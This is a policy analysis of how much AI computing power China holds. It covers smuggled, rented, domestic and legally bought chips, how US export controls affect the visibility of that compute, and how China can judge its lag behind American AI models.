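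For training, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised the figure by half because he suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their use. He then estimated how many models all Chinese developers train in a year, including failed experiments, and calculated a total of 298 million chip-hours. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% use provides about 2,336 hours, so this training needs about 128,000 chips. Adding the chips that serve users brings the total to about 558,000.

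Finally, Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or in data centres that are still starting up. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million. A 30% share would give 1.9 million, and a 10% share would give 5.6 million.

The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the two authors worked separately and compared results only after finishing. Corvino's count depends mostly on the 20% figure, which he took from conversations and from the range other people propose. He says both counts could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

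He also seems to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at a given moment. On average, about 271,000 are working, with 237,000 serving users and about 34,000 training models. If 20% of all chips are working, the total is about 1.4 million, half his figure of 2.8 million. His figure implies that fewer than one chip in ten is working, just below the bottom of his range.

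The estimate of demand is also uncertain. A ChinaTalk reader noted that Chinese officials put the country's daily use at 140 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and calculated that this would need 7.3 million H100e. That assumes 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour, the rate Corvino used for American business customers. But Corvino's figure for casual users implies about 12.5 million tokens per chip-hour, at which the same use would need only about 470,000 chips. Even that is twice his estimate of the number of chips serving users, so either the official figure includes a lot of very light work or he missed a large amount of demand.

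### How many chips smugglers have brought in

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the first careful estimate of chip smuggling into China (CNAS, 2025). Its median was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. Its researchers extrapolated from reported cases and what sellers told journalists. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Some sellers described labelling shipments as tea or toys.

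Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the AI computing power smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these reports cover between 10% and 80% of smuggling, most likely about a quarter. After discounting for false reports and chips that never arrived, it reaches a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. This gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

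| Smuggled compute (H100e) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI calculated the CNAS figures in this table by converting the chip count to H100e. Zakaria treated each of the 140,000 chips as equal to an H100, although some were probably older A100s. Epoch AI's 2025 figure is higher than his because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and faster generation.

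The three estimates are related. Zakaria took his 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on CNAS's method. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list of diversions. Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, the list's total falls by about two-fifths.

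C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, looked for direct traces in documents. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report published in September, describes three pathways:

- Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for US$1.7 million, usually as a small part of a larger contract.
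- From 2023 to 2025, 50 shipments worth about US$13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- Megaspeed, which imported US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has a complicated ownership structure, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) gives examples of the purchases. A state-owned institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for a communications platform that included four A100s. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for a system with two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

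These records are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese buyers, but they are a poor basis for estimating the total. The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent of the US$2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the volume, because C4ADS counted only chips that documents name explicitly.

Trade statistics point to larger amounts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but countries' trade records often differ for other reasons, such as how each country classifies goods passing through a port.

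New allegations can still change estimates quickly. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report by The Information that one network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least US$7.5 billion, into China. The report relied on two people, and it is unclear how many of these chips are already counted in other cases. If the figure is right and none were already counted, this network alone moved about 1.5 times as many chips as the roughly 157,000 on Epoch AI's list.

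### Rented chips and the Hong Kong stockpile

Remote access is the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources of compute and the least certain in absolute terms. Some contracts are public or have appeared in the press. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips remotely. Zakaria gave known projects like this one a narrow range of estimates, and gave larger ones, such as the cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, a wider range. He then multiplied the result to allow for unreported contracts. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

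King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The low end adds up rentals that the press and companies have reported. For the high end, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, then subtracted chips that Chinese companies had bought, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips that American AI laboratories use. The remaining 9 million is the most that cloud companies could be renting to all customers, including those outside China. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end.

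Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader objected that distance should not matter much, which seems right because chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building during training. The reader thought Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's figures put the share at 52%, or 45% if rentals are at the low end of King's estimate.

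None of these totals includes the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile would equal about 600,000 H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China bought legally before 2026. If Chinese officials let the chips in, the total would rise from 2.8 million to about 3.4 million H100e, and the share of smuggled and rented chips would fall to 43%. But chips in storage add nothing to China's computing power, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached the mainland.

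The stockpile figure is uncertain because it comes from two unnamed sources cited by CNA. But market prices suggest that few H200s are reaching mainland China. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market there were reportedly asking about US$900,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier.

It is also unclear how many H200s China will let in. CNA cites a July report that Chinese officials may approve fewer than 200,000 in total. James puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, while King puts it at 75,000.

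### How much Huawei produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered the same figure for 2025 and called it a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to Ascend chips.

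Huawei's 910C chip combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which China can make only in small amounts. Epoch AI therefore based its 2026 estimate on the supply of memory. It expects 750,000 chips with slower memory that is easier to obtain, 430,000 that mostly use an old stockpile of Samsung memory, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with smuggled memory, for a total of 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number.

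Much of the 2025 output also relied on foreign dies and memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, so it overstates what China can make alone. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The dispute affects China's total more than the comparison with Nvidia. Halving ChinaTalk's figure for Huawei would lower China's total by about 350,000 H100e, or an eighth. But Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's at 23 million. Even using Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei and its lowest for Nvidia, Huawei would produce no more than 6% as much as Nvidia.

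### Where H100-equivalents mislead

The 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e because each has about 15% of an H100's peak speed. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as a full H100 for running models, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e.

Analysts usually compare chips by how fast they calculate with eight-bit numbers, but many new models use four-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips can process about twice as fast. Figures in H100 equivalents (H100e) therefore understate the computing power of the smuggled Blackwells and of most of the newest American chips. Huawei's chips, by contrast, perform worse in use than their specifications suggest, partly because Nvidia's software is more mature.

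ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries, each with computing power equal to 2 million Nvidia H100 chips (2 million H100e). One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, and the other has 7 million, including only 50,000 of the newest. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of models, because weaker chips must exchange data more often during training, over connections much slower than their memory. In a group of eight Nvidia Blackwell chips, for example, the chips can read 64 terabytes a second from memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second with one another.

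A government that knew China's total computing power exactly would still need to know how many good chips are in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Official figures

Chinese officials also publish totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an industry conference figure of 788 exaflops for the country's capacity in June 2025, measured in 16-bit calculations. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. An H100 performs nearly a thousandth of that at the same precision, so the figure equals about 800,000 H100e. A government speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e if the precision is the same.

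That is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China, but it may not confirm that count. The official total doubled in six months, while the market research firm IDC had projected growth of about a third, to 1,037 exaflops. Officials may have changed what they count. It is also unclear whether they include smuggled chips, which are legal to sell in China.

A U.S. Federal Reserve staff note (2026) plots Chinese computing clusters up to July 2025 but describes the figures as lower bounds, because they cover only systems that researchers have verified. Its chart of planned clusters omits China for lack of information.

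### What the range does to the American lead

According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners of AI compute (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. That is 14.2 million of the 20 million H100e worldwide. Epoch AI puts Google's custom chips alone at almost 4 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. To compare the two countries, the table divides the 14.2 million by ChinaTalk's figures.

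| What counts as Chinese compute | Low Chinese estimate | Central estimate | High Chinese estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | 12 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Chips in China and rented abroad | 8 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

These ratios are rough because they leave out other American owners, such as xAI, and count some chips for both sides, since Chinese companies rent from Oracle and possibly others. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, which gives the United States 72% of compute since 2022 and China about 10%, implies a ratio of about 7 to 1. King expects the compute China owns in 2026 to be less than 5% of the American figure, a ratio of more than 20 to 1.

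The American lead can also be measured in time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If the total stock grows at the same pace, a lead of 3 to 1 means that American companies had as much computing power about 14 months ago as China has now, and a lead of 8 to 1 means they had it about 27 months ago. That difference matters to an official deciding how much time the United States can spend on safety. Estimates of the stock also go out of date quickly, since Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than everything the industry sold from 2022 to 2025.

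The uncertainty is mostly about the size of the American lead. The United States is ahead in every estimate in the table, whereas American estimates during the missile gap put the wrong country ahead. China could match the United States only if it rented most of the 9 million H100e in King's upper bound.

Uncertainty about China's total compute still causes trouble for policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed in December 2025 to cap that total at 10% of America's. ChinaTalk's estimates put the chips inside China at 8%, 13% or 21% of the 14.2 million, so officials could not tell whether China had already passed the limit. His later bill, the SCALE Act, would instead allow exports of chips up to 110% as powerful as the best ones China can make in large numbers. Officials could check that by testing a Chinese chip, though they would still have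 to judge what counts as large numbers.

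## Whether export controls hide Chinese computing power from the United States

ChinaTalk estimates that China has computing power equivalent to between 1.8 million and 4.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, and American export controls may be one reason the range is so wide. Legal chip sales to Chinese companies leave records that analysts can count. The controls push those companies towards smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and Chinese-made chips, which are all harder to count. If so, controls meant to keep the United States ahead also make it harder for American officials to know how far ahead it is.

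### Which chips are hardest to count

The table gives the width of ChinaTalk's 90% range for each source of compute as a percentage of the central estimate. A low percentage means good visibility.

| Source of compute | Width of the range (H100e) | Width as a share of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 175,000 | 38% |
| Chinese-made chips | 540,000 | 60% |
| Remote access | 1,200,000 | 117% |
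| Smuggled chips | 1,150,000 | 255% |

Analysts know most about the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, which make up 16% of the total compute but only 6% of the uncertainty. Their figures for Chinese-made chips are nearly as good. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the compute and more than three-quarters of the uncertainty.

But legal purchases are easy to count partly because of the controls. Before October 2022 Nvidia sold the same A100 all over the world, so analysts have to estimate how many went to China. ChinaTalk puts the number at about 198,000 and says this estimate is the main source of uncertainty in its range for legal purchases. Nvidia made the later A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so the number of H20s it sold is roughly the number that went to China.

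The central estimate for the A100s is only about 62,000 H100e. If they account for half of the 175,000 H100e range, their own range is 140% of that estimate, proportionally wider than the range for rented chips. If they account for two-thirds, it is 187%. So the one chip that Nvidia sold to China in large numbers without restriction may be among the hardest to count.

Without the controls, analysts would have had to estimate China's share of Nvidia's total sales from the company's accounts, which are a rough guide to where chips go. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore because it sent the bills there, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%.

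Still, few people had a reason to count Chinese A100s in 2021, and a government that wanted the number could have asked Nvidia. American officials may also know more than outside analysts today. The Commerce Department knows how many H200 sales it has licensed, but it has been slow to disclose the number. In April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testified that no H200s had gone to China. Senator Chris Coons then asked him for the numbers licensed and shipped, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). In July another Commerce official told Congress that a small number of sales had gone through.

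ChinaTalk hopes that the US government has a secret estimate that is better than the public ones. If it does, the controls hide less from Washington than the table suggests, and the public is like the Americans who argued about Soviet missiles without seeing the spy-plane photographs.

### Whether the controls moved the buyers

Smuggling is the clearest effect of the controls, since buyers don't need to smuggle chips they can buy legally. According to ChinaTalk, smuggling became important in 2024, after the United States banned the H800, and grew in 2025, when Chinese companies also lost access to the H20. It cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought at least US$1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in a single quarter of 2025. The timing is consistent with the controls causing the smuggling, although ChinaTalk partly assumes this link by starting its count in 2024.

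Since then, the Chinese government has held up imports of H200s, which gives Chinese companies another reason to turn to smugglers.

Chinese companies' rental of computing power abroad also grew after the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and attributes this to data centres that supplied computing power to China. Chinese companies with customers abroad, such as ByteDance, would have wanted some foreign data centres even without the controls. But MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes a senator citing reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had trained models in them. Training doesn't have to be close to customers, so these companies could have done it in China if they had had the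 chips.

Companies also react to controls they expect. In November 2026, after news reports about Nvidia's dealings with one of its customers, Chinese companies tried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared the United States would restrict it, according to three people quoted in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026).

Chinese-made chips fit the argument least well. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips, and the Chinese government had wanted a domestic chip industry for much longer. Huawei already faced other American trade restrictions by then, so the United States still had some influence on its decision. The controls probably increased demand for Huawei's chips, but nobody knows how many it would have sold without them.

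The H200 case also shows that lifting a control doesn't automatically bring buyers back to legal sales. Even if the United States dropped all its controls, Chinese import policy would still limit the number of legal sales for analysts to count.

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal at the time. American officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed categorically denies this.

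The American investigation began in 2024, when the Commerce Department detected suspicious activity through its monitoring, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

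Late in 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. Grunewald cites a report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023 and that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 (37%) missing. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, though it did not say how many it had found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia counted every one. A rental company earns nothing from chips in a warehouse, so a large number there would need an explanation, such as a delay in building data centres. Nvidia has an interest in the result, because evidence of smuggling would strengthen the case for restricting its sales. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to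 carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. The law firm works for Megaspeed, so its count won't be fully independent either.

In a letter published in October 2025, Senator Cotton treated the Megaspeed case as diversion through shell companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025), but officials have made a weaker claim. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say any diversion took place, and found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. One of the six other companies is reportedly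 a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says it has never diverted restricted chips.

Singapore has been investigating separately since February 2025. Its home affairs ministry says that servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and that investigators examined whether they then went elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence. They gave her a stern warning because they judged that she had knowingly understated her role in the company, according to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said the investigation into the company is still open, according to Reuters' *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*.

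Malaysia might be able to provide the most information about where the servers went. But Chuah (2026), in *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*, reported on 10 November that the country had not begun an investigation, although Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology in a year.

The American and Singaporean governments have not combined what they know. Singapore says it learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June 2025 inspection. It has since asked repeatedly for American help in getting information from Supermicro, and says it has received little. When reporters asked the Justice Department about this, it referred them to an old press statement, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*.

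The case supports both sides of the visibility argument. Nvidia counted Megaspeed's chips because the US government asked it to, and the government asked because it controls those chips. Without the controls, nobody would have sent agents to look for the 136,000 chips. But Alibaba might then have bought its chips directly from Nvidia, and finding them would not have required an audit.

The location of the missing chips also matters less for estimating China's total compute than for a prosecution. Chinese companies were probably renting many of them if they were in Malaysia, and probably using them if they were in China, so they belong in the total either way unless they were unused in a warehouse. Their location matters more to officials who want to cut off access, because the United States can stop a Malaysian data centre from renting out chips but has little power over chips in China.

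### The review of remote access

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, enforcement staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing how Chinese companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad.

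Drawing on a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that US enforcement staff are listing the countries where black markets move chips into China and those where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Their review of remote use was unusual because such use was legal.

The review suggests that American officials had limited knowledge of Chinese compute. Almost four years after the first controls, they were still working out which countries to look at, and a strong Chinese model had prompted them to begin this work. Knowing the countries would also not tell them the number of chips.

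But data-centre operators know who their customers are, and many operators are in countries friendly to the United States, so the controls did not make rental inherently hard to see. BIS lacked information about these customers because its rules covered the movement of goods. It had even advised that providing computing capacity fell outside those rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators therefore had no general duty to tell BIS about their Chinese customers.

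Supporters of the controls blame weak enforcement for such gaps. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, discussed guidance that the Commerce Department issued on 31 May. The guidance reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and let those subsidiaries keep using the chips they already had. FDD infers that American companies had been selling to the subsidiaries illicitly, and calls for stronger rules. That inference is uncertain, because Commerce may only have been clarifying an unclear rule. But FDD's general point is a reasonable reply to the visibility argument, because gaps in the controls can hide as much computing power as the controls themselves.

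The remote-access rule of November 2026 should close part of this gap. To show that it did not know about a restricted use, an exporter must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not provide the information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. American companies can avoid the new licence requirement in five countries, including Malaysia and Thailand, if they report to the Commerce Department.

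These records will not give officials a running total, because exporters keep many of them and BIS would have to ask for them. The main threshold is about 760 H100s per data centre, so Chinese companies could stay below it by renting smaller amounts in many places. The rule counts linked data centres together, but officials would have to find the links.

The rule may also give companies a reason to hide what they did in the past. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now holds that supplying rented compute to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. BIS's announcement (2026) likewise described the rule as preventing companies from getting round "existing restrictions". An operator that discussed its Chinese customers openly last year, believing it was obeying the law, might now prefer to say nothing. Some of those customers will turn to smugglers or Huawei instead, and the table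 suggests that smuggled chips are much harder to count than rented ones.

### Court cases and procurement records

The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. Prosecutors have to prove what happened to particular shipments, so their cases can give analysts better evidence than anonymous sellers. But a court case covers only the smuggling that investigators noticed, often years later. A case can also make an estimate more accurate without narrowing its range, as the Supermicro charges did for ChinaTalk's smuggling figure.

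Figures for fines are less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that BIS announced nearly US$420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China, and that the transfers had not stopped. About US$350 million of that came from cases against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and neither case helps in counting AI chips in China.

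Investigators can also look for diverted servers by checking whether a buyer could power them. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company, OBON, that reportedly received at least US$2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. He calculates that they would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. This mismatch doesn't prove that the servers left Thailand.

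Chinese buyers also leave records, because public bodies there publish tenders. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes a New York Times report based on research by the data company WireScreen, which looked at 3,800 procurement records and found about 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware between 2019 and 2025. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with A100s to run a password-cracking program.

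Unlike Nvidia's accounts, these tenders show the buyer and sometimes the purpose, but they are poor evidence of quantity. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won contracts since 2022 with organisations that were on the Entity List or had military ties. The average contract was worth about US$250,000. But an award doesn't prove that the winning bidder delivered anything, and not every contract included Nvidia products. Some of the buyers' names were also blacked out.

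Nvidia replied that companies can join its partner network without receiving its products, and that China has enough domestic chips for every military use. Its spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than appear in the tenders. This is a fair objection to estimating China's compute from the tenders, but the concern about military use remains, since a unit that cracks passwords needs only a few servers.

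American export law doesn't make it a crime in China to buy restricted chips, which is probably why so many buyers asked for them in public tenders. If Chinese officials punished such purchases or stopped publishing the tenders, this evidence would disappear.

### When the Chinese side stops publishing

Chinese supercomputers offer a precedent. The TOP500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year, using test results that their owners submit voluntarily. China had more than 200 entries in 2020 but only about 50 in 2025. In 2021, news reports described two Chinese machines that were probably among the fastest in the world, but neither has appeared on the list.

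The United States put the supercomputer maker Sugon on the Entity List in 2019 and added several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2021. A common explanation is that Chinese owners stopped submitting results to avoid more sanctions. The timing fits, and a published entry would help American officials identify a machine's owner and parts suppliers.

Sanctions haven't always led China to hide its computers. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to Chinese supercomputing centres. A year later China entered a machine with Chinese-made processors in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, and it took first place. Chinese officials presumably wanted the world to know that China could do without Intel. A sanctioned country may hide its computers when it has more to gain from secrecy than from prestige.

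Outsiders could still learn about the newer machines. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation on one of the missing machines, and the scientists had to describe the computer in their paper. American officials lost a standard measurement for comparing it with other machines, but they still knew that it existed and roughly how it worked.

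It is harder to tell whether the controls have made AI laboratories more secretive. In 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that they had trained a language model on 96 servers with eight A100s each. Two years after the first controls, DeepSeek was just as open, saying it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. But Chinese companies had been free to buy H800s for a year, so DeepSeek had little reason to hide them.

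A laboratory with banned chips has a reason not to disclose them, so outsiders may learn about them from other companies' records. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

American companies have also become less open. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the hardware and the amount of compute it had used, though export controls gave it no reason to. If Chinese laboratories now publish less about their chips, commercial secrecy could explain it. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of export controls would require comparing Chinese and American papers from before and after the October 2022 controls.

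### What open sales would reveal

With open sales, Nvidia would know which Chinese company bought its chips and where it delivered them. It might also learn how the buyer used them, since large customers ask for technical help. The House Select Committee on China (2026) criticized Nvidia for giving such support, and used the company's records to argue that its engineers had helped DeepSeek reach frontier performance.

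Even so, a delivery address doesn't show who uses a chip or what for. A Chinese cloud company can rent the same server to an online shop and a military institute on the same day. It can also resell the server or move it to another building. American agents were able to inspect Megaspeed because Singapore let them in, but Chinese officials suspect that Nvidia's chips have hidden security flaws and seem unlikely to welcome regular American inspections.

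In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, some senators called it "extremely implausible" that Nvidia could check who uses the chips it ships directly to China, given that companies had allegedly diverted chips meant for South-East Asia. In 2025 Jensen Huang said he had seen no evidence of diversion, in the same month that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. He may have been telling the truth but not known where the chips had gone.

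ChinaTalk says American officials should be able to examine cloud companies' operations even without restricting them, and suggests requiring the companies to identify their customers. Because such rules could work with or without limits on sales, the government could see more of China's compute than it does now while keeping export controls, and lifting the controls wouldn't guarantee that it could keep track.

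### The range with and without controls

To settle the question, analysts would have to compare the range of their estimates of Chinese computing power with the range they would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe the second range, but ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough calculation.

Suppose that without the controls, China had the same total compute and the same share of it came from Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies would have bought all the smuggled chips legally, along with half of those they now rent abroad. That would move about 965,000 H100e into legal sales. How much compute the controls hide depends on how well analysts could count those chips.

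| How well analysts could count the extra legal sales | Width of the total range (H100e) | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| As well as today's legal purchases (range of 38%) | 1.7 million | 45% narrower |
| As badly as the A100s, if those cause half of the legal range (140%) | 2.7 million | 13% narrower |
| As badly as the A100s, if those cause two-thirds of it (187%) | 3.1 million | 2% wider |

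The controls may therefore have almost doubled the range or made no difference to it. The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because larger sales to China would be easier to find in company accounts than the A100s were. The calculation also assumes that American officials know no more than ChinaTalk does.

A comparison over time would need fewer assumptions. Analysts could apply ChinaTalk's method to the chips that China had in September 2022, just before the controls, and see whether the range was proportionally narrower than today's. They could then repeat the current estimate in late 2027, when the remote-access rule will have been in force for a year. If the rule works as intended, the range for rented chips should shrink, and analysts could check whether the ranges for smuggled and Chinese-made chips have grown by more.

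## How China can judge its distance from the American frontier

American officials struggle to count China's chips, but they can examine many of its best models directly. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the models and test them. The strongest American models are closed, and outsiders can use them only through services that the companies control. China, which trails by most measures, therefore can't examine American models as closely as the United States can examine Chinese ones.

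### What Beijing can and cannot see

Chinese officials can read American companies' accounts, watch data centres go up and follow benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers and testers score each new model. But these sources show little of what happens inside a laboratory. Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025 lists the computing used to train Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as unknown, and its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, while it has confident estimates for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. If the GPT-5 figure is right, OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing as DeepSeek did for R1, but a Chinese planner would have to take that on trust.

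Chinese scholars have noticed that developers are disclosing less. A Fudan University commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40.

China can get some of this information from the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish evaluations of Chinese models, according to its parent agency, NIST. To do this, CAISI also has to test American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) includes scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of the safeguards in their public versions switched off. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

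A Chinese official could learn from an American document how strong some American models are without their restrictions. But such a document would not normally cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff, and an outsider can only guess how much better that model is.

### How large the measured lag is

Analysts usually measure the gap as the number of months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the American model it matches. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

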